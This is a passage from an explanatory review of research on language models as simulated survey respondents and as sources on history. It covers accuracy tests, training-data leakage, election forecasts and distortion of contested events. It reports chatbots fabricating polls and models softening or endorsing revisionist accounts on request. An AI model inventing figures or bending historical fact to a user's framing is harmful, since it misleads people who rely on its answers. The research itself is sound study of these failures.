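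The Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (September 2026) concludes that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly and make especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. Like Verasight, Pew interviews real people, but as a nonprofit it has less to lose commercially if simulation works.

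### Favourable results from the market-research industry

Companies that sell or use simulations have reported better results. A team led by Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics and Ben Warner of Electric Twin gave the same questionnaire to samples from several online survey platforms and to Electric Twin's synthetic audience. According to CMOtech UK, the synthetic results fell within the range of the human samples on most questions.

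Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reports that the platforms' estimates of voting differed by 10 to 20 points, even though they used identical quotas. If one platform puts a party at 30% and another at 50%, a simulated figure of 31% falls within the range even if the true figure is 49%. Falling within the platforms' range is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, but the width of that range is good evidence that cheap online samples are often a poor benchmark. A buyer who would otherwise use the worst of those platforms might lose little by choosing the simulation.

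Models that rate a product from 1 to 5 tend to give the same few numbers. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier and colleagues (2025) instead had the model write a sentence about whether it would buy the product, then used software to compare the sentence's meaning with reference statements for each point on the scale. A lukewarm sentence might count mostly as a 3 and partly as a 4, which restores some of the spread in ratings.

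One study tested a method for simulating survey respondents with a language model on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The method reached about 90% of the reliability that human samples achieve when compared with one another, and the spread of its ratings looked realistic. A company could reasonably use it to decide which of twenty toothpaste ideas deserve a real test. But the human benchmark was what people said they would buy, so the study doesn't show that the method predicts sales.

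In Verasight's tests, simulations of market research did much worse than simulations of political polls. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, recall large errors on brand awareness and product testing. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Maier and colleagues, who mainly measured whether products came out in the right order, while Verasight measured errors in percentages. Maier and colleagues' method of turning a model's words into ratings may also have improved their results.

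### What separates the successes from the failures

Accuracy varies widely with the topic of the question. Morris and Leff invited pollsters and market researchers to submit their own questions, put them to 2,000 American adults, and had GPT-5.2 answer as each of those adults. On 52 questions that allowed a single answer, the mean absolute error was 14.5 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the average share of people choosing each option, which was 17% because the questions had 305 options in total.

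Errors averaged 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care. The best and worst questions show the pattern more clearly:

| Question | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable | 2.5 points |
| Whether capitalism works for the average American | 3.4 points |
| Interest in visiting a "Trump Land" theme park | 3.8 points |
| Whether customer service is getting better or worse | 27 points |
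| Personal experience of inadequate medical care | 30 points |
| Whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones | 33 points |

Trump Land doesn't exist, so the model's training data is unlikely to include many polls about it. The model's good result on this question suggests that answers to a new question can still be easy to predict if they depend largely on people's politics. The personas included each person's 2024 vote, which is very useful for predicting opinions about a Trump theme park but much less useful for predicting a bad experience in hospital.

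The result on medical care also bears on Heartland Forward's figure for complications in pregnancy and childbirth. Aaru's system differs from Verasight's and may be better. But simulated answers about personal experience were among the least accurate in this test, and anyone who relies on a simulation for such answers needs evidence that it can get them right.

The accuracy of simulated answers depends on a question's format as well as its topic. Morris and Leff also included questions that let people choose several answers. One asked which animals they could defeat unarmed, from a list that included a rat, a gorilla and a velociraptor. GPT-5.2 usually chose only one or two options. Across all these questions, it never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people had selected. The errors were so large that Morris and Leff left these questions out of their main analysis and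 advise against simulating them.

Small groups produce some of the largest errors, up to 30 points in Verasight's first test, but part of this error comes from the human data. In a poll of 1,500 people, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about 15 members. If opinion in the group is evenly split, chance alone would put the poll's figure for it 10 points off on average, so even a perfect simulation would appear to be wrong by that much. Small samples don't explain the errors for larger groups. In the same test, the simulated results for Black respondents were also off by up to 15 points, and in THESEUS the errors were large for Democrats and Republicans, although the sample included many of both.

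Adding detail about a person helps if it is relevant to the question, but more detail isn't always better. When the political scientists who tested ChatGPT 3.5 left politics out of the personas, errors rose sharply for feelings about parties and ideological groups but changed much less for feelings about most racial and religious groups. Verasight's second report, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, added people's voting history and their view of Trump's tariffs and switched to GPT-5. Estimates of the generic ballot became more accurate, but estimates of Trump's approval became less accurate, and the simulation was off by 11.3 points on immigration. The two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues used may have worked better because they covered many subjects in people's own words.

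Most of these tests took place in the United States, which has an unusual amount of published polling for models to learn from. There have been successes elsewhere, such as the Chilean study *Emulating Public Opinion*, which got excellent results on some questions about trust. But its accuracy varied a lot between questions and groups, as *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* points out.

Wang used two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to simulate respondents' answers to 42 European Social Survey questions in 30 countries, then compared the simulated country averages with the real ones for each question. When the persona contained only gender, age and birth year, the typical correlation was −0.03, so the simulation provided no useful information about how the countries differed. Adding the name of the country raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding further details, such as education,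 income and political identity, did not consistently improve it.

Within each country, the simulated answers barely predicted which individuals held which views. The model seems to have used a typical answer for each country and hardly adjusted it for the particular person. The larger models that Suchecki and Florès tested, with more informative personas, did somewhat better at matching individuals, but the match was still weak. Agreement with the real national averages doesn't show where the typical answers came from. If the model gives trusting answers for Danes, it may have learned to do so from survey results or from what other people write about Danes.

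The wording of the answer scale could reverse the results. Some questions in the European survey use high numbers for less of something, and Wang's prompts for most questions gave only a range of numbers. On some of these reversed questions, the model ranked the countries backwards. Naming the two ends of the scale in words fixed the problem. A researcher without real data for comparison would have had no way to notice the error.

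Wang also compared the simulations with a much simpler method that uses no language model and estimates a country's average answer from the real survey results of neighbouring countries. This method ranked the countries about as well as the simulations did, and its estimates were closer to the countries' actual averages than those from any version of the simulation.

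## Recall of old polls versus prediction of new opinion

The fourth premise is that simulated answers also match real ones for new questions and for dates after the training text ends. Most comparisons with existing surveys can't test this, because the results were public before developers trained the models. Leakage occurs when a model's training text contains the answers a researcher is testing it on. A model trained on a report that 62% of Americans support some policy can repeat that figure without simulating how people would answer.

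Suppose a researcher thinks that a model either has memorised published results or can predict opinion, and considers the two equally likely. A model that has memorised the results might come within 3 points of an old survey 95% of the time, and a model that can predict opinion might do so 80% of the time. A match with an old survey would then lower the probability that the model can predict opinion from 50% to 46%. On a question nobody has asked before, the memorising model might get that close only 20% of the time, by luck, while the predicting model might still do so 80% of the time. A match on the new question would therefore raise the probability that the model can predict opinion from 50% to 80%.

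Researchers have three main ways to separate recall from prediction:

1. Ask questions that no pollster has asked, so that there is no published answer to recall.
2. Ask about opinions or events that came after the model's training.
3. Give the model some of a person's answers and have it predict the same person's answers to different questions. Published percentages don't reveal who gave which answer.

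### Signs of leakage

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had sixteen models estimate survey percentages, mostly by asking for them directly. They expressed each model's accuracy as a sample size. A model is worth $r$ respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of $r$ people. When opinion splits 60/40, a sample of 23 people typically misses by about 10 points and a sample of 345 by about 2.6.

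Across seven older survey programmes, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 respondents. On the 21 questions from the widely cited General Social Survey it was worth 345, compared with 13 to 79 on each of the other programmes. Models do better on American questions in general, which may explain part of the difference. But Bang and colleagues also collected 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after every model had been trained. Most of these polls were American or Western European, and no model was worth more than 49 respondents on them. The models ranked in almost the same order as on the older surveys, so leakage may inflate scores without much affecting which model is best.

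Asking a model what it remembers is a less reliable check. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked three models for the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey, ten times per question, and told them to answer only if they recalled the figures. Every time, the models answered that they did not. However, a figure may influence a model's estimates even if the model can't recite it, and the paper acknowledges that the models may have seen individual respondents' data.

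*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested whether 37 models could reproduce the wording of Lithuanian survey questions. This ability was not clearly related to how well they simulated respondents (a correlation of −0.04). This is some evidence against the idea that memorisation explains good simulations, although a model could have memorised a survey's results without its wording.

### Questions that nobody had asked

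Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that models can do more than recall. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, they simulated the 1,271 people who had answered a Baltimore survey in 2025, giving GPT-4.1 each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that would be new in the 2026 survey. The researchers registered the predictions publicly on 8 July 2026, before anyone had answered the new survey, so the model couldn't have memorised the results.

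They wanted to help survey designers choose questions, so they tested whether the simulation ranked the questions as people did. In the table, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The last column compares rankings from two random halves of the 1,161 people who took the 2026 survey, which shows how reliable the human rankings are.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation and real answers | Two halves of the real sample |
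|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Two simple statistical forecasts based on the 2025 answers reached only 0.22 and 0.19 for the average answer, so the model improved on them. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but leaving them out raised the correlation to 0.80, so memory of earlier Baltimore results doesn't explain the success. The model's training text may still have included surveys from elsewhere that asked much the same questions in different words, for example about satisfaction with local shops.

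Conservatives and liberals barely differed on these questions, and even the two halves of the real sample matched poorly on where they differed, so the failure on ideology is less serious than it looks.

The percentages were much less accurate than the rankings. The simulated and real answer distributions differed detectably on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of simulated residents walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of real ones, and 4% of simulated residents knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real ones. A survey designer could use these results to drop a question that nearly everyone would answer the same way, but a journalist couldn't use them to report how many people in Baltimore walk.

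This result comes from one metropolitan area and only 22 questions, and the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.71 runs from 0.34 to 0.90. The personas were also unusually detailed, so an operator who knows only a person's age, race and income shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

### Opinion after the training text ends

A poll conducted after a model's training can still ask an old question, and most opinions change slowly, so a model can come close to the new result by repeating an old one. In Baltimore, for instance, the ranking of 44 repeated questions by average answer was almost identical in 2025 and 2026 (a correlation of 0.98). Suppose that a president's approval was 42% when the training text ended and is 40% now. A model that answers 42% is only 2 points off, but it has missed the whole change. A model shows that it can predict new opinion only if its answers are closer to the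 new poll than the last poll's results are.

Parikh and colleagues also looked at how models' daily estimates changed during the 2024 presidential campaign. Many models gave the same figure for Kamala Harris's favourability for days at a time, and GPT-4o's figure for Donald Trump never changed. The models still overestimated Harris's favourability after the figures were smoothed over seven days, so a few unusual days didn't cause the error. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o estimated her favourability at above 80%, when the polls were close to an even split.

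Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models may have done worse on Harris because less text about her was available. She had become the candidate only months earlier, while Trump had been in the news for a decade. They also suggest that training text may overrepresent some media and online communities.

The prompts asked for the result of an exit poll after the election, not for opinion that day, so a sensible forecaster wouldn't have changed the estimate with every new poll. This could justify some of the steadiness in the estimates, but not figures above 80%.

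### The 2026 Senate races

Elections held after a model's training are a cleaner test, because the outcome doesn't exist when the model is trained and the official count is more reliable than a survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports such a test on 14 competitive races. Morris, Leff and Enns drew 1,000 personas for each state from a table that divides the population into 21 million combinations of traits. They adjusted this table to match the results of the 2024 election and the Pew Research Center's 2026 party identification figures. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate, and the team froze the forecasts five weeks before election day.

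They compared the forecasts with preliminary results as of 5 November, and with polling averages from the day they froze the forecasts. The root-mean-square error in the table is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
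| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The simulation did worse on every measure, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence that it is less accurate. It picked the winner correctly in one fewer race. If the two methods were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, a gap in error at least this large (8.3 versus 6.4) would arise by chance about a third of the time.

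The 14 races also weren't 14 separate tests, because a national shift in opinion affects all of them. The squared error of a set of forecasts is the square of their average lean plus the variance of the errors around it. Removing the lean leaves

$$\sqrt{8.3^2 - 5.7^2} \approx 6.0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{6.4^2 - 3.8^2} \approx 5.1$$

for the simulation and the polls. About two-thirds of the difference in squared error therefore comes from the lean, which could easily be different in another election. Some of both methods' errors may also reflect voters who changed their minds in the last five weeks.

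The simulation usually got the direction of the differences between groups of voters right when compared with the CNN Voter Poll (a correlation of 0.79), but it made the differences too small. Its largest errors were for young voters, independents who didn't lean toward either party and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Past votes and party loyalty provide little information about these people, so the model had less to base its estimates on.

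Verasight had the same commercial interest as in its earlier tests, and it also supplied data to another 2026 election survey, The Voter Poll by SSRS, so a win for the simulation would have been awkward for the company. Freezing the forecasts stopped the team from adjusting them after the results came in. But the team chose the races and built the simulation itself, and a company that sells simulations might have built a better one. The fairest conclusion is that a careful simulation, built with a good deal of human data, came fairly close to the polls in one election without beating them.

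### One person's answers to different questions

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict individuals' answers in a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan after the January 2024 elections. Three open models received five demographic facts about each person and the person's answers to 28 questions, then predicted the answers to 14 other questions on related subjects. The prompts also included the distribution of answers in the population, so the models didn't need to recall it.

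For comparison, the researchers trained two statistical models, a logistic regression and a random forest, on data from other respondents to the same survey. Logistic regression estimates the probability of each answer from a weighted sum of a person's traits, and a random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees.

| Method | Answers predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Always guess the most common answer | 46.6% |
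| Logistic regression on demographic facts | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest on demographic facts and 28 answers | 58.3% |

Ku and colleagues stress that the best language model, Qwen, reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy without training on anyone in the survey. But always guessing the most common answer reaches 80% of the random forest's accuracy. Qwen improved on that guess by 5.5 points, a little less than half the random forest's gain of 11.7. The random forest learned from about 960 people's answers each time, which is a large advantage, but many survey researchers have such data too.

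The result is still evidence of some real prediction, because memorising every published percentage from the survey wouldn't reveal which respondents gave the less common answers.

The language models did best where party loyalty largely determines the answer. They averaged 67% accuracy on the question of which party would do most to improve welfare, and the random forest averaged 66%. On whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China, the central division in its politics, the language models averaged 23% and the random forest 56%. Exact matches are difficult on that question because it used a scale from 0 to 10, but the random forest predicted answers on the same scale.

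Post-training that makes models cautious about sensitive subjects may also have contributed. To test this, the researchers disabled the models' tendency to refuse requests. Gemma's accuracy on the independence question rose from 12% to 18.5%, but gpt-oss's fell from 28% to 19%, so caution can't be the whole explanation.

### Memory, inference or stereotype

A model that does well on a new question may have inferred the answer from the whole persona or applied a stereotype about one trait. In an unfinished draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) examined models' mistakes to try to find out which. They used 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a survey with more than 17,000 respondents. They chose 2021 because the training text of all the models probably covered it.

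The models' totals were less accurate than they should have been if the models had simply been repeating published results. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest average error, at 8 points, and was off by 30 on its worst question. The models answered as one person at a time, so a memorised total may have been little help. Bang and colleagues instead asked most of their models directly for percentages, which makes recall much easier.

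At the level of individuals, the best model gave the right answer 72% of the time. To check whether this was better than following the majority, Shor and colleagues calculated

$$\frac{E_1 - E_2}{E_1}$$

where $E_1$ is the number of errors from always guessing the majority's view and $E_2$ is the model's number of errors. The best score was 0.35, which means that the model avoided about a third of the mistakes that guessing the majority would have produced.

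Most of the models' apparent skill came from using a persona's party, Democrat or Republican. Shor and colleagues found much less evidence that the models used other traits accurately. The party stereotypes were also less accurate for Republicans, for whom every model had a larger typical error than for Democrats. GPT-4.1 nano's typical error was 24 points for Republicans and 8 for Democrats.

The draft concludes that models do much worse on unusual combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. Its figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo only partly support this. The model's average error was slightly lower for Black Republicans (27 points) than for White Republicans (29), but it identified the majority's view on only half of the questions for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for White Republicans. The data included only 121 Black Republicans.

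The order of the details in a persona also affected the estimates. Shor and colleagues shuffled the details 100 times for 200 respondents, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate of support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. If the model were reproducing a memorised figure or carefully inferring a person's opinion, putting race before age in the prompt should not change the estimate that much. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may be less sensitive to order.

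A stereotype can still be enough to predict answers to a new question, such as Verasight's question about "Trump Land". Morris and colleagues point out that models can also learn from thousands of published polls about Trump. Party affiliation is less useful for predicting whether someone in Baltimore opened a window yesterday.

### Whether live news solves the problem

Access to the web or today's news did not reliably improve models' estimates in two tests, though companies that sell simulations can argue that it frees their models from depending on old training text. In the 2024 campaign, web access made estimates more changeable but not more accurate, according to Parikh and colleagues. A web-connected version of Claude Sonnet changed its figure for Trump almost every day. When Verasight added news to its prompts, errors grew on most questions.

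*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system for the 2026 House elections. Its personas had biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, current news, and they reasoned in several stages before choosing a candidate. This moved the estimates in the right direction, toward the Democrats, but too far. The simulation put the Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas that used news favoured the Democrats more than those that relied on memory, although the difference was very uncertain. Verasight's simulation of the Senate races, by contrast, erred toward the Republicans.

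A model with a search tool can also find the latest poll and repeat it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's September 2024 prediction of Harris's favourability came with an explanation that the figure assumed a slight improvement on current polls. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found fabricated polls in chatbots' answers about 15 midterm races.

Bang and colleagues tested how models use a recent poll result, with 44 questions that a weekly American poll had repeated within five weeks. The earlier result alone predicted the later one as accurately as a poll of 286 people would, while the models without it were only as accurate as polls of 18 to 86 people. Given the earlier result in its prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 changed it by less than a point on average and was as accurate as a poll of 390 people. The other models showed no clear improvement over the earlier result.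 The best model may therefore have added a little accuracy, but nearly all of the accuracy came from the earlier poll's respondents.

Recent polls on other questions helped much less. When given no real answers, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 30 respondents on questions from the weekly poll. Showing it other pollsters' results from the same week raised this to 31, and showing it results from the previous week's report raised it to 33. If nobody has asked about a subject recently, searching for polls on other subjects probably won't help much.

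A researcher could test whether live news helps a model predict opinion by letting the model read the news but blocking every page that reports a poll. The researcher would then need to compare the model's forecast with the last published result, on questions where opinion has clearly moved. A model that only repeats polls would fail this test, even if its answers look up to date when it can read the polls.

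Another approach is to use a model to read what people write instead of having it invent respondents. *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* describes sampling social media accounts and using a language model to identify each user's likely demographic traits and voting behaviour from their posts. The researchers then adjust the results to match the population and correct for the unusual mix of people who post. They applied the method to the 2020 presidential election, whose result was already known, so this was not a test of prediction. But if enough of those users change their minds and post about it, the estimate can change even if no pollster has asked them.

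## Language models as sources on past events

A researcher can check a simulated poll by asking real people the same question, but can check a claim about 1557 only against what people of that time and later writers left behind.

A language model's statement about the past is a reconstruction, mostly from later writing, and its provenance is lost. It isn't a record, because the event didn't produce it in the way that a death produces a clerk's entry in a burial register. It isn't testimony either, because a witness vouches for a statement and can be asked how they know it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that a language model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The model has learned from what witnesses and historians wrote, but nobody takes responsibility for the new sentence. The paper predicts that training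 preserves the general patterns of a kind of writing better than it preserves who made a claim, what counts against it or the exact words, so a model could write just like a museum curator and still get the event wrong.

### One claim, with and without sources

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. They had in mind the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded and spread radiation across the Urals. The label instead described a dam that burst on 24 August on "the Nyadverka River", swept away villages and killed hundreds of people.

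A historian would first ask who wrote the label and from what position. It sounds like a curator's work because the prompt asked for a museum label, but no curator wrote it. A reader therefore can't allow for the writer's motives, as they could if a Soviet official or a survivor had written it. The historian would then ask where the details came from, but nobody can trace the river, the date or the deaths to any document.

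The last question is what corroborates the claim. The reader has to look for the river on a map and for the flood in independent accounts. Asking the same model again doesn't help, and asking another model helps only a little because models share many errors.

Now suppose the model has a search tool and cites an official statement from the time that calls the disaster a small industrial accident. According to Ortu and colleagues, this is how Soviet officials described it when they mentioned it at all. The reader can now open a document and see who wrote it. The officials were well placed to know what had happened, but they had strong reasons to hide it, so an authentic and correctly quoted source could still support a false label. Corroboration would have to come from evidence the officials didn't control, such as the accounts of evacuated villagers or measurements of radiation in the soil.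 However, a search finds only what somebody has digitised, which may not include the villagers' accounts.

### Four kinds of error

People often call any false statement by a model a hallucination, but errors about history differ in how a reader can detect them:

| Error | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | A burst dam instead of a nuclear accident | Find an independent account of the event |
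| Invented source | A book that no library holds | Search a catalogue |
| Real source misread | An opponent's objection taken for the author's own view | Read the passage in context |
| Contested account presented as settled | One country's version of a territorial dispute | Find out what historians disagree about |

Invented sources are the easiest errors to detect, and they seem to have become less common. *The leading AI models are now good historians*, a historian's newsletter post from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, reports that a year earlier ChatGPT would invent sources or recommend terrible ones when asked for further reading, but that the author no longer had this problem. This is one user's experience, and requests for records that never existed are a harder test.

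Misreadings are harder to notice because the source is real. For *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) had GPT-5.5 label the emotions in paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books, then studied two cases where its labels differed from theirs. One paragraph came from a 1647 pamphlet in which the witch-hunter Matthew Hopkins answered his critics' objections, listed as numbered queries. In it, Hopkins first describes how 29 people in his part of Essex were condemned at once, and the text then runs on into the next query, which objects that poor people were being condemned for natural marks on their bodies. GPT-5.5 labelled the paragraph as sad. Johansen and colleagues chose anger and fear, because any sadness belonged to the critics and Hopkins showed no remorse.

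The other paragraph came from a letter by Thomas Forde, a royalist, published in 1660. Forde wrote that the men who had wanted Charles I dead were now ready to engrave *Utinam viveres* ("if only you were living") on his statue. According to the Roman historian Suetonius, people protested against Julius Caesar by writing these words on a statue of the Brutus who had driven out Rome's kings. Forde had turned a slogan against monarchy into a lament for a king, but GPT-5.5 detected anger and sadness and no irony.

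The historians had an advantage because they consulted the whole books and modern scholarship, while GPT-5.5 had only the paragraphs. But researchers who process old documents in bulk often give models fragments like these.

A reader who doesn't know that a dispute exists won't notice that an account is contested. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) put 14 statements about Romania's past to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. In all four languages, the models agreed almost perfectly about the wartime Antonescu regime's responsibility for crimes of the Holocaust. But only 38% of the answers in Hungarian agreed with the overall majority on whether Transylvania had a mostly Romanian population in 1918. Even within one language, models gave the same answer in all four runs only 75–81% of the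 time.

Some of this certainty came from the prompt, which demanded a yes or no and ruled out "it depends". The models might have described the disputes if the prompt had allowed explanations. Still, someone who gets a confident answer in one language has no sign that asking in another might produce the opposite answer.

### High marks on history exams

Models have become much better at answering factual questions about history. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) recounts that seven models from the era of GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o scored between 33.6% and 46% on HiST-LLM, an older test of world history on which guessing would score 25%.

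Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models the 2023 to 2025 history papers from Poland's school-leaving exam. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. Every model reached at least the 94th percentile. The papers and official answers are online, so the models may have benefited from seeing them in training, but they did about as well on the 2025 paper as on the 2023 one. Most models did worse on Polish history than on world history, by up to 10.8 points, though the gap was negligible for the top two.

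The models did worst on a question that required them to decide which of two passages from a chronicle described later events. Six of the eight models scored zero in all three attempts. They compared the contents of the passages without considering who had written them and in what circumstances, which Trzoss and colleagues call "source decontextualization". In other answers, models named the right people or ideas but put them in the wrong period, especially in questions about communist Poland. Such failures were uncommon, as only 8% of all short answers scored zero. But historians spend much more of their time than exam candidates do working out how to read a source.

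Some essay topics called for an argument against a thesis, such as the claim that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 agreed with such theses in two-thirds of its attempts. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right side. The marks are therefore almost no guide to whether an essay's main argument is correct. A student who starts with a false thesis may well get a fluent, well-organised defence of it.

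Specialist questions are much harder for models. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, had historians write 400 questions about the imperial examinations that selected China's officials for over 1,300 years. Each question had about 27 marking criteria. On questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning, the best of 18 models scored 28 out of 100, and half scored below 15. Models did far better at writing an essay in the style of an examination candidate, with the best one scoring 87.

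The models did worst at bringing together conflicting views. Most met no more than 12% of the criteria for this, and the best met 23%. Only 97 of the 10,891 criteria covered this skill, so the percentages are imprecise, but nearly all the models were weak at it. A model that can't weigh conflicting accounts is likely to present one of them as settled.

Giving models retrieved passages did little to close the gap with historians who could consult references. Models given such passages averaged about 20 points, compared with 21 to 23 when the prompt told them to answer as a historian. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good digitised material about ancient China, as the passages were often irrelevant or full of errors. The best models were competitive with historians on reasoning, but on terms and facts they were far behind historians with references. Stronger models released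 since both studies would probably score higher.

### How the request shapes the account

Ortu and colleagues collected 500 events from 45 countries and regions that governments or political movements have denied or distorted. They wrote a factual account and a revisionist account of each event, then asked language models for text about it in eleven formats, from textbook passages to social-media posts. Three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account than to the revisionist one. The table shows the share of answers that were not.

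| Model | Neutral request | Request for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

In response to neutral requests, models endorsed the revisionist account outright in at most 4.2% of the answers that departed from the facts. More often, they softened or left out the worst facts, or gave both accounts equal weight. A softened answer might call a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Giving both accounts equal weight makes a well-documented event look like a matter of opinion, which is the reverse of presenting a contested account as settled.

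Accuracy also varied with the format requested. Social-media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches departed from the facts most often, and fact checks, structured records and textbook passages least often. Part of this difference comes from the test itself, because a debate brief is supposed to present both sides.

The figures for revisionist requests mostly measure how readily models follow instructions. A teacher might ask for propaganda to show a class how it works, and a model that wrote it would count as failing. But some users don't realise how much their question assumes. If a model defends a government's version of events almost every time someone asks it to, its defence is not evidence that the version is true.

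No professional historians helped write the reference accounts, and the tests covered only mid-sized models. In a check of 30 answers, the judging models' majority verdict matched that of human raters 86% of the time.

### Reading temperatures from old chronicles

Researchers also use models to turn old documents into data. The model then has a real source in its prompt, so the main risk is that it will misread many documents in the same way.

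For centuries before regular thermometer readings, people described the weather in chronicles and diaries. Climatologists convert these descriptions into the Pfister index, which rates each month from −3 for very cold to +3 for very warm, relative to what was normal in that place. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, asked six models to rate 702 quotations on this index. The quotations dated from 1500 to 2000 and were mostly in German. They subtracted the experts' rating from each model's rating to find its bias.

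| Model | Bias, 1500s | Bias, 1700s | Bias, 1900–1949 | Bias, 1950–2000 | Drift per century | Drift with dates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.33 | −0.27 | +1.01 | +0.81 | +0.34 | +0.35 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.53 | −0.33 | +0.59 | +0.21 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Kimi-K2.6-Fast | −0.55 | −0.11 | +0.66 | +0.29 | +0.26 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | −0.48 | −0.38 | +0.59 | +0.11 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
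| Qwen3.7-Plus | −0.30 | −0.02 | +0.64 | +0.28 | +0.20 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.68 | −0.48 | +0.20 | −0.52 | +0.13 | +0.12 |

All six models rated sixteenth-century months too cold and early-twentieth-century months too warm. Every model's bias fell after 1950, and Claude's ratings were too cold overall. But chance would rarely produce an upward drift this strong in even one model (p < 0.01), and all six showed it.

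The sample could explain some of the drift, because the 300 quotations from before 1900 were split evenly between cold, normal and warm months, while the 402 later ones were not. So Creanga and Dinu also looked at each type of month separately. Gemini's drift was strongest in cold months. It rated one report of an ice jam in January 1942 at +2.5, while the experts rated it −3.

Creanga and Dinu tested whether the models were relying on dates in the text by replacing every four-digit year with a placeholder and deleting phrases such as *Anno Domini*. The drift hardly changed in the four models they retested. They conclude that the models probably apply a present-day assumption about the climate instead of working out a quotation's era from its date.

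The test shows that the drift doesn't depend on explicit dates, but the cause of the drift is less certain. If a model applied the same modern assumption to every quotation, its ratings should be too warm by a similar amount in every century, so something else in the text must vary with its age. Old spelling can reveal a text's rough date, and some two-digit years remained. Creanga and Dinu also suggest that weather words may have changed meaning, so that a "severe frost" in 1550 may not have been the same as one in 1950.

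A standard accuracy check could easily miss the drift. On the twentieth-century quotations, Gemini's ratings correlated at 0.32 with the experts', about the same as the ratings from a simple statistical method based on word frequencies. But Gemini's average error was 1.7 points, compared with 0.9 for the simpler method. A constant error doesn't affect correlation, and a slow drift barely affects it if individual errors are large. The year of the quotation explained only about 1–5% of the variation in the models' errors.

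The drift matters much more when a researcher compares centuries. Let $\bar{m}$ be a model's average rating for a period, $\bar{y}$ the experts' average, $t$ the date in centuries and $b$ the drift per century. Apart from chance variation, the difference between two periods is

$$\bar{m}_2 - \bar{m}_1 = (\bar{y}_2 - \bar{y}_1) + b\,(t_2 - t_1)$$

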